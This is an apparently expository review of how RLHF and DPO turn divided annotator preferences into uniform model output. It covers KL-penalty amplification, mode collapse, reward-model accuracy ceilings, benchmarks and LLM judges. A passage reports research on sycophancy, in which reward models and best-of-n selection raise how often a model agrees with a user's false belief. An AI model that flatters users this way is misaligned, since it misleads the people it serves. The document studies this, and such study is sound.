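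To test for overoptimisation, Duan and colleagues used Gemma models to generate up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, let different reward models choose the best, and scored the choices with a gold reward model. With Gemma 2 2B, they compared three reward models. The standard one gave its choices the highest scores, but those choices received the lowest gold scores. They interpret this as overoptimisation. But they had added no label noise, so the result doesn't show whether fewer wrong labels would have prevented it.

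Researchers could test directly whether label noise worsens overoptimisation by reversing different shares of the labels, training a reward model on each version, and optimising policies against each model to different degrees. If it does, quality should begin to fall sooner when more labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues varied both the noise rate and the strength of the KL penalty. If noise had harmed their policies mainly by letting them move too far from the reference model, a stronger penalty should have helped. It generally didn't, and for summaries with random or stochastic noise it sometimes made the results worse. This is some evidence against overoptimisation as the main cause of the harm they measured, but only for DPO on a fixed set of pairs, where the policy was unlikely to find new responses that a reward model would overrate.

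## How divided preferences become one-sided text

A reward model can predict annotators' votes exactly and still train a policy that almost always writes the response the majority prefers. Policy training divides the reward gap between two responses by β, the weight of the KL penalty. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so a gap that reflects a modest majority becomes ten to a hundred times larger when it sets the odds of what the policy writes. This improves the text if the minority's labels were mistakes, but if they expressed a different taste, the policy rarely writes answers that many people would have preferred.

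### From a vote to a share of the output

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer response B to response A, and the reward model has learned this vote exactly. The reward gap is then the log-odds of the vote, log [p / (1 − p)]. For two responses, the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty becomes

π(B) / π(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)] × exp[(r(B) − r(A)) / β]

where π₀ is the reference model. Replacing the reward gap with the log-odds of the vote gives

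π(B) / π(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

The policy's odds are the vote odds raised to the power 1/β, times the reference odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) proved an equivalent formula in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same optimal policy.

If β = 1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the policy would write each response as often as annotators choose it. With β = 0.1 and the same reference model, the policy raises the vote odds to the tenth power. A 55–45 vote has odds of 1.22, which become about 7.4, so the policy writes the majority's response 88% of the time. The table shows this percentage for several votes, first with equal reference probabilities and then with a reference model that makes the minority's response 100 times as likely as the majority's.

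| Vote | β = 0.1, equal reference odds | β = 0.1, reference favours minority 100 to 1 | β = 0.01, reference favours minority 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 60% | 1.5% | 35% |
| 55–45 | 88% | 7% | almost 100% |
| 60–40 | 98% | 37% | almost 100% |
| 80–20 | 99.9999% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

When the reference model strongly favours the minority's response, the policy will favour it too if the majority is narrow. With β = 0.1, the majority needs about 61% of the vote to overcome reference odds of 100 to 1. With a smaller majority, the text can still be one-sided, but in the minority's favour. After a 55–45 vote, for example, the policy writes the minority's response 93% of the time. With β = 0.01, the reference model hardly matters unless the vote is very close.

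Odds of 100 to 1 are ordinary for whole responses. If two summaries are each 50 words long, and the reference model assigns each word of one summary a 10% lower probability on average, it will write that summary about 190 times less often than the other. The formula also applies to kinds of response, which readers usually care about more than exact wordings. If every detailed summary has one score and every brief summary has another, the reference odds are the total probability of the detailed summaries divided by that of the brief ones.

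### How real training differs from the formula

The formula assumes a perfect reward model and an optimal policy, which developers don't have. Reward models learn from limited data, so the reward gaps they assign to new pairs don't match the votes, which can make the text more one-sided than the votes would. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on majority labels, its average confidence was 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called ties. With β = 0.1 and equal reference odds, a gap of that size would give one of the two tied responses 99.9% of the output.

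Other departures make the text less one-sided. Developers stop training early, and a policy learns only from the responses it generates. If the reference model writes a certain kind of answer once in 10,000 attempts, the policy may never receive a reward for it, even if it would have been popular with annotators.

A policy may also be unable to represent the optimum. A language model writes one word at a time from a fixed set of parameters, so it can't produce every possible distribution over whole texts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this for tasks in which each response is either valid or invalid. Of the policies the model can represent, training favours one with a low KL divergence from the ideal distribution. Two such policies can differ in how far they have moved from the reference model and in how often they give a valid response, and the comparison multiplies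 the second difference by 1/β. With a small β, a slightly higher rate of valid responses outweighs any loss of variety, so the paper makes the qualitative prediction that training tends towards a policy that repeats a few safe answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes, apparently to the contrary, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the best policy gives every response some probability if the reference model does, and the formula above has the same property. But after an 80–20 vote with β = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the policy would write the minority's response about once in a million attempts, so almost no user would see it.

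### A factual question, a story and a question of values

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a response that names Canberra as the capital of Australia, and 40% prefer one that names Sydney. With β = 0.1 and equal reference odds, the policy names Canberra 98% of the time. The policy is more accurate than the annotators because training has worked like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues make the same point about random errors, and suggest that some overweighting of the majority helps when labels are noisy. But if 55% of annotators believed that the capital was Sydney, the same training would produce the wrong answer 88% of the time.

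The second request is for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer stories about a parent and 45% prefer stories about a sibling. The policy then writes about a parent 88% of the time. A user who asks for one story may be happy with it, so ratings of single responses won't reveal any loss. The loss appears when a user asks for ten ideas, or when thousands of users receive similar stories. Even weak preferences can have this effect. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, annotators with no strong preference between two synonyms split almost evenly, but the optimal policy can still use one of the words nearly all the time.

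Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on a question of values, the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Their formula extends to several responses if a single set of scores can reproduce everyone's choices. With β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the policy would recommend a higher minimum wage about 99.996% of the time.

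Slocum and colleagues suggest that a language model should ideally reflect the range of views in the population, but varied output may not be the best way to do this. If the policy gave each answer in proportion to its support, one user in ten would read that lower taxes on the wealthy are the best solution, with no mention of the alternatives. A response that explained all four positions could serve every user, and a policy could give it every time. Whether training produces such a response depends on whether annotators prefer it to their own side's answer.

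#### When users ask for the other view

A one-sided answer does less harm if users can still get a different one by asking. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable actions, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then asked them new questions, with or without an instruction to answer from a stated point of view.

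With supervised training, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed, including on topics not in the training data. In most of these failures, the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and left their default answers mostly unchanged.

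Dierking and colleagues also found both effects with RLHF and DPO, and a weaker KL penalty made the models harder to steer. In some RLHF runs, they reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions to imitate disagreement. They report that the default answers moved towards the trained side in every set-up they evaluated. Their training was deliberately narrow, and they don't claim that it represents deployed models, which learn from many kinds of data. Even so, the experiment shows that one-sided training can make a model harder to steer as well as shift its default answers.

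#### A slight tilt towards agreement

Annotators' shared leanings can matter as much as their disagreements. Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and the reference model goes along with it 20% of the time. If annotators prefer the agreeing response by 55 to 45, perhaps because it sounds more supportive, the best policy with β = 0.1 will agree 65% of the time. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the same preference would raise this to 7%.

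Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, under weak optimisation, agreement rises when agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the reward model can reproduce annotators' choices, this happens when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are above zero. A majority for agreement in most pairs is therefore not enough, because one pair with a 95–5 vote for correction would outweigh nine pairs with a 55–45 vote for agreement.

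To see how often reward models favor agreeing with the user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then sampled several ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, the chosen response agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreeing responses had the higher average score, and less often on the other prompts.

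This is good evidence that selection amplifies a tilt in the scores in either direction. The evidence that the tilt comes from human labels is more theoretical, because the experiment measured finished reward models and did not vary the labels used to train them.

### Separating variety from closeness to the reference model

The KL penalty has two effects, and a single coefficient controls both. It rewards entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more responses. It also penalises responses that the reference model would be unlikely to write, through a term called the cross-entropy. Slocum and colleagues give each term its own coefficient in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. The policy maximises

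expected reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy with the reference model

When α equals β, this is the usual objective. In general, the optimal policy for two responses satisfies

π(B) / π(A) = [π₀(B) / π₀(A)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

With α = 1, the vote odds are unchanged, so if the reference odds are equal, the policy writes each response in proportion to its votes. Removing the KL penalty would reduce variety further, because without any entropy term the best policy would always write the highest-scoring response. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty for lost variety, but their criticism is better read as applying to small values of β and to having only one coefficient to adjust.

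A developer could also restore the original vote odds by setting β to 1 in the usual objective, but the policy would then stay very close to the reference model. If the reference model favoured the minority's response by 100 to 1, the majority's response would make up only 1.2% of the output after a 55–45 vote, compared with 44% under Soft Preference Learning with α = 1 and β = 0.1.

#### Effects on variety and quality

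Slocum and colleagues compared their method with DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF. The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable at each step. They tried this with DPO, alone and combined with three rules that exclude the least likely words. For their method, they kept β at 0.1 and raised α up to 11 times that value.

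A test of Soft Preference Learning used 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. It measured variety by how much the responses differed in meaning, logic and content, and quality by a language model's evaluations on a chatbot benchmark, a separate reward model's scores, and the responses' likelihood under the reference model. In all nine pairings of a variety measure with a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. It beat every sampling method in six of them.

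The paper's stories about a doctor show the difference. Both printed DPO examples are about a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a temperature of 1.4, one of the DPO stories breaks down into stray code and fragments of words. When α is twice β, the two examples have different doctors and different relatives, though one story mentions a brother who hasn't been introduced.

Varied answers also helped with difficult mathematics when a model could make many attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more of the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, than DPO did. It matched DPO's result with only 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because concentrating on the best guess helps when a user gets a single answer.

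#### Costs

Raising α eventually lowers quality, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values between β and 1. They suggest noisy labels as one reason, since a policy that represents every vote also represents the mistaken ones. Another possible reason is that the formula flattens the reference model's odds. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, those odds are raised to the power 0.1, so million-to-one odds of fluent text over garbled text shrink to about four to one. Unless the reward model strongly penalises garbled text, the policy will write more of it.

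Moderate values avoid most of this damage but fall far short of proportional representation. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the setting that produced the more varied doctor stories, the majority's response to an 80–20 vote still makes up 99.9% of the output if the reference odds are equal. For a 55–45 vote, it makes up 73% instead of 88%. The method therefore restores variety mainly where annotators are almost evenly split. Developers who want minority views to appear at a particular rate need a more direct method.

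Dierking and colleagues propose a training method for questions of this kind. The developer chooses how often each point of view should appear, and training maximises reward while keeping the model's responses close to those shares. A language model judges which view each response expresses. In their experiments, the method improved reward on one cultural dimension while moving the answers on another closer to the chosen shares. Someone must also decide which questions should have more than one answer.

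### A shared liking for typical text

Text can become uniform even if annotators agree with one another. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar and predictable writing, and that reward models learn this preference. They add it to the reward as a term proportional to the logarithm of the text's probability under the reference model:

r(x, y) = true quality + a × log π₀(y | x)

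If several responses have the same true quality, the best policy gives each a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)^(1 + a/β). Any preference for typical text (a > 0) therefore makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. Amplifying a majority preference, by contrast, can move the policy away from what the reference model usually writes.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the preference for typical text using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. On average, annotators rated the more typical response as more helpful. The estimated strength of this preference, a, was 0.57 using one large language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, both clearly above zero.

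These results are evidence that annotators prefer typical text, but there is reason to doubt that this preference explains most of the lost variety. Equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness. The more predictable response may often be clearer, and annotators would then be right to find it more helpful.

The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because the estimates use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Suppose each token in one 100-token response is on average 10% less likely than in another. If the ratings are on the same scale as the reward, applying the measured preference of 0.57 to the per-token average would multiply the more typical response's odds by only about 1.8 at β = 0.1. Applying it to the whole response, as the formula does, would multiply them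 by about 10²⁶. So the measured preference alone doesn't show that the sharpening is severe.

#### Asking for several answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that changing the prompt could recover much of the variety without retraining. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those from a direct request, and recovered about 67% of the variety the model had before preference training. More capable models benefited more.

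Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this prompt did no better overall than a plain request for a list of all possible answers. When GPT-4o gave as many as 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request achieved 92.8% coverage and the request with probabilities achieved 87.2%. With a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. Asking for several answers at once seems to account for much of the gain. The results with both prompts show that a model can produce many answers even if it nearly always gives the same one when asked for only one.

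### The training objective

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the training objective itself causes mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few of the good responses it could give. They point out that small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, as they do in the two-response formula. A collapsed policy may therefore be a successful solution to the objective developers chose, and a better training algorithm would only reach it more reliably. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence doesn't necessarily preserve variety, though researchers often expect it to.

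Their analysis also covers responses with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. The best policy keeps the reference model's odds between these responses, whatever β is. If two solutions earn the same reward and the reference model produces one 100 times as often as the other, so will the best policy.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy adds reward to good responses that the reference model rarely writes. If the reference model is 100 times as likely to write one good response as another, and β = 0.1, an extra reward of 0.46 for the rarer one makes them equally likely. They report more variety without a loss of quality in language and chemistry tasks. The method suits problems with several correct solutions. When people's preferences are divided, the developer must first decide which responses count as good, and the method then treats all of them equally,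 whether 80% or 20% of people prefer them.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, find that the training process can also make a policy drop responses that are as good as the ones it keeps. In their simplified model, each update to a response is proportional to how often the policy already produces it. If two responses with the same reward have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the rest of the output is worse, the first receives a larger update. This increases its lead, which makes later updates larger still. The policy can end up producing only one of the two.

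This result depends on some responses being worse than others. If every response had the same reward, none would score better than expected and nothing would change. The equation also describes training on reward alone. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference odds, but they consider it fragile and in need of careful tuning. Their clearest demonstration is in a small grid world with four equally good regions, where a standard algorithm settled on one region while their modified version found all four. This mechanism is a plausible cause of uniform text when developers train without a KL penalty, but the grid world doesn't show how large the effect is in language models.

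### Earlier training stages

Some of the variety disappears before preference training begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked variety through Olmo 3, a family of open language models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. They compared three lines of 7-billion-parameter models with the same starting point. The Think line learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, the Instruct line learned from a broader range of sources, and the RL-Zero line used reinforcement learning without a supervised stage or DPO.

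For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 responses and measured the average difference in meaning between them. The table shows how much of the starting model's variety remained after each stage.

| Model line | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

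In the Think line, almost all the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use preference pairs. In the Instruct line, DPO removed a further 23 percentage points. The two lines ended with similar variety, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little from the Think line because there was little variety left to remove. So the order of the stages affects how much of the loss each one appears to cause. The Instruct line's 62% is a partial recovery, because its supervised training started from the Think model, which had already lost most of its variety.

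These results are strong evidence that preference training is not the only cause of uniform text. They are weaker evidence about divided human preferences, because a GPT model had judged some of the pairs in the Instruct line's DPO data. Reinforcement learning can also reduce variety, despite the high figure for RL-Zero. On the GSM8K mathematics questions, the reinforcement-learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the starting model's variety.

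Supervised fine-tuning produces the reference model, so if it has already made one kind of answer rare, the reference odds in the two-response formula favor the common kind before preference training starts. If a majority also prefers the common kind, preference training will make the rare kind even rarer.

#### How much of the loss is useful

Losing variety can be an improvement if the missing responses were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues checked this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the models were giving a narrower range of correct responses. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the loss came from removing wrong answers.

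The trade-off was starker for stories, which don't have a correct answer. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the starting model's variety, measured as the number of clearly different stories among the 16. A language-model judge still chose their stories over the starting model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety but won only about half of its comparisons, probably because none of its rewards were for creative writing. The models that wrote better stories also wrote more similar ones, but the comparison can't show whether improving the stories required losing variety.

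On prompts from PRISM, many of which concern contested values, the Think model's responses lost 78% of their variety in meaning but still contradicted one another fairly often. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of positions or inconsistency.

The responses often became more varied in vocabulary as their meaning became more uniform, so a developer who counted only distinct words and phrases could conclude that variety had increased. Karouzos and colleagues also tried turning off the Think models' step-by-step reasoning, which made their answers less accurate but hardly more varied. They conclude that developers can't fix the problem after training. This test doesn't justify such a strong claim, since asking for several answers at once does recover some variety.

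### Models that vary too much

More variety is not always closer to what people would write. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found models that varied too little and others that varied too much. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question match, and divided the model's rate by the rate for people:

collision ratio = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two people's answers match

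A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. If people split 55–45, two people chosen at random give the same answer 50.5% of the time. If a policy amplifies that split to 88–12, two of its answers match 79% of the time, so the ratio is about 1.6. A model that answers 50–50 when people split 80–20 has a ratio of 0.74.

Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys. For three of the models, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9. They also compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions to programming problems, and found ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The same kind of training can therefore leave a model too uniform on one task and too varied on another.

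Supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. The gap between the two matching rates provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's, so a model that closely imitates people's answers must have about the right variety.

This doesn't contradict the results for preference training, because Skobelev and colleagues studied imitation of human answers. They note that the distortions built into preference objectives persist however much preference data a developer collects. Their remedy also needs a sample of the answers people give, which preference pairs don't provide. A ratio of 1 also doesn't guarantee that the answers are representative. If people split 55–45 and a model splits 45–55, the model's answers are as varied as people's, but it gives the minority answer more often.

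## Judging quality when the judges disagree

Training can improve text by one measure and worsen it by another, so anyone who claims that it lowered quality has to say who or what judged the text. Researchers studying how annotator disagreement affects generated text have evaluated that text in at least five ways.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Human acceptability | The share of people who find a response good enough | Which of two acceptable responses people like more |
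| Win rate | How often a judge prefers one model's response to another's | Whether the losing response was acceptable too |
| Overlap with a reference text | The words a response shares with a human-written one | Good responses in other words, and false ones in similar words |
| Gold reward score | The score from a reward model that researchers treat as the truth | Any fault in that reward model |
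| Variety | How much several responses to one prompt differ | Whether the responses are any good |

Suppose ten people read a long and a short answer to "Is a gold or a silver necklace a better gift?" Six prefer the long answer but would accept the short one. The other four find the long answer useless and accept only the short one. The long answer wins 60% of the comparisons, but everyone accepts the short answer and only 60% accept the long one. The long answer therefore ranks higher by win rate, and the short one ranks higher by acceptance rate. Neither measure is wrong, so the developer has to decide which matters more.

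### The ceiling on accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it gives the preferred response the higher score. The model makes only one prediction per pair, so it can't match every annotator's label when annotators disagree. If they split 75% to 25% on every test pair, a model that always picks the majority's choice will match only 75% of individual labels on average, and more training can't raise that figure.

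In real test sets, annotators agree more on some pairs than on others. If a share p of annotators prefers response B, the best possible accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p. The ceiling for the whole test set is the average of these values. For example, a test set with half its pairs unanimous and half split 60–40 has a ceiling of 80%.

The ceiling rises to 100% if the test set records what the majority of all annotators prefer, but most projects ask only a few people. When the population splits 75–25, the majority among three randomly chosen annotators matches the population's majority on 84% of pairs. A model that always predicted the population's majority would appear wrong on the other 16%.

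The highest accuracy a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which people agree with one another. If annotators split 75–25 on every pair, two of them agree 62.5% of the time, but a model that always predicts the majority preference matches an annotator 75% of the time. A model with 70% accuracy would therefore match a person more often than another person does and still fall short of the ceiling. The same effect can make an AI judge look better than human. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, and any two of them gave the same label 57.6% of the time on average. An AI judge matched the majority label 67.9% of the time, but its kappa with each individual was between 0.53 and 0.58, close to the human average of 0.53. The majority label was easier to match because it averages out individual differences.

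*SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for rating scientific figures, warns against concluding from its results that its AI system judges better than people. The system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first measures agreement with an average and the second measures agreement between individuals.

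An agreement rate alone gives only a range for the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. With the 72% agreement on Reddit summaries, the ceiling would be 83% if annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, but only 72% if they were unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. A reward model with 72% accuracy on such labels could already be at that ceiling or up to 11 points below it.

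Some researchers correct for the ceiling by assuming that each item has a right answer and that people miss it at random. *TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, used a human agreement rate of 71.7% to calculate that a typical annotator is right 83.9% of the time. On that basis, a model that matched individual annotators on 60.3% of items would match the right answer on 68.9%. But where people sincerely want different trips, the "right answer" in this calculation is only the majority's preference.

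*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) recommends that benchmarks report accuracy alongside an estimate of the error that no model could avoid. It estimates that this unavoidable error makes up a third or more of the total error in GoEmotions, a dataset of emotion labels. Such estimates are less precise when each item has few annotators, as is usual in preference data.

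### Reading reward-model benchmarks

The ceiling matters less for benchmarks that have right answers. *RewardBench* (2024), the most widely used test of reward models, gives each prompt a chosen response and a rejected one. Some pairs contrast correct code with buggy code. By 2025, parts of the benchmark had become too easy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a simple judge based on GPT-4o scored above 97% on every coding subset and over 90% on a mathematics subset.

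Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. They avoided using human preferences as labels because preferences are subjective. Depending on the subject, they labelled responses using programs that check whether instructions were followed, two language models that had to agree on a response's accuracy, or manual verification. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best in their 2025 results, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% at recognising on-topic answers but only 66.3% at recognising answers that followed precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

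If the labels are right, most of the missing 16 points are faults that better reward models could correct. For the same reason, a high score is little evidence of how a reward model treats divided preferences. In the safety category, Malik and colleagues were deliberately cautious about areas where users might disagree about what a model should do.

The benchmark's Ties subset comes closest to testing this. It has 102 prompts with several equally valid answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. The subset can reveal an arbitrary preference for "red" over "green", but people don't disagree about those answers as they do about refusals. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) left the subset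 out of its evaluation, in which a judge had to pick the best of four responses.

Newer benchmarks cover AI agents as well as chat. *OSReward* (2026) tests reward models for agents that operate computers. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 89.7%, just below the 90% that developers commonly want before using a judge in training. A different model scored highest on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight however common each is.

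### Language models that judge responses

Many evaluations now use a language model instead of people to compare responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. This average doesn't show how a model judges responses that people disagree about.

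Zhang and colleagues examined those cases using the same MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs they had used to test reward models. They gave a language model the judging prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular chatbot benchmark, and counted how often it named a winner instead of a tie.

| Human judgements of the pair | Judge names a winner, MultiPref | Judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
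| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when people disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed, but not when they disagreed most strongly. It also called more ties when people did. It could therefore detect that two responses were similar in quality, but not that people strongly disagreed about them.

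#### Refusals and clarifying questions

Zhang and colleagues then examined which responses the judge preferred in diverging MultiPref pairs whose prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose the complying one 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4% of the time, and called the rest ties. When both refused, responses that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 76.7% of the time. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 70.7% of their comparisons.

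For unclear requests, the judge gave responses that asked for clarification an average score of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for responses that answered several possible readings of the request. The judge scored each response separately.

They also checked WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses a language model as its judge. They used a reward model trained to predict the spread of human ratings to pick out the 50 prompts most likely to divide people. For 21 of these, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. In six other cases, one model asked the user for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five of them.

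A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse whenever some users would consider compliance unsafe, or to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. These results show that such a model would lose points for following that policy consistently. It is harder to establish that the penalty is unfair, because Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of annotators preferred compliance in the same pairs. The judge may partly have followed a human majority. People dislike blunt refusals too. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. Clarifying questions may also score low because the judge sees only one reply and can't credit the better answer that would follow.

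#### Signs of disagreement in AI judgements

Other ways of using language models do reveal some human disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) let models answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and their answers were less certain on questions that divided human annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagreed with one another far more about texts that divided people. Developers could therefore learn more from several models' judgments than from one model's choice of winner.

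Both studies had models classify texts rather than compare responses, so the result may not apply to comparisons. Ambiguous wording can confuse both people and models, but if people disagree about answer length and all the models prefer long answers, the models' judgments may not reflect that disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models generally predicted human disagreement poorly.

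### When a more accurate reward model doesn't train a better policy

Even when everyone agrees on the right answers, a reward model's accuracy doesn't determine how useful it will be in training. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train small T5 language models to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions, stopping a run if the model moved too far from its starting point. They used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and varied accuracy by training each for different lengths of time. Accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for factuality, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness.

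For all three qualities, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model, not the most accurate one. Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models led to overfitting.

The evidence for the paradox is weak. Other reward models, not people, judged the policies. Those judges had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best reward models used in training. Chance could also produce the pattern. Many reward models are moderately accurate and only one is the most accurate, so random variation would often put one of the moderate ones first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one family of policies and one reward-model design.

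#### The role of reward variance

A stronger explanation for why accuracy isn't enough comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the distance between them. They measure this distance with reward variance, the average squared difference between a response's score and the mean score, over responses that the policy would write:

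reward variance = average of (r(x, y) − mean score for x)²

Suppose the policy writes summaries A and B equally often and B is better. One reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.2, a variance of 0.25. Another scores them 0.69 and 0.71, a variance of 0.0001. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the second provides almost no signal for improving the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. The 2,500-fold drop in variance here therefore raises the minimum time about 14-fold if nothing else changes.

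To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models and measured its progress with a gold reward model. They made one reward model by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. The others ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly, but they had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and improved the policy faster. After one pass through the training prompts, the improvement in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94.

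The correlations come from only a handful of reward models, including the one built to have low variance. The advantage was also temporary, because the gold score levelled off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and could eventually fall. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's own scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the best text. The best reward model also depended on the starting policy.

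When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a reward model that correctly gives them similar scores also produces low reward variance, so the policy learns slowly from them. That is good when no answer suits everybody, but if the disagreement came from annotators' mistakes, it delays learning the better answer.

#### Choosing a reward model

Accuracy is a better guide when a developer uses a reward model only to select among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

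In PPO training with 17 reward models, the benchmark identified the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies performed much worse when they and the reward model came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to go with worse training results.

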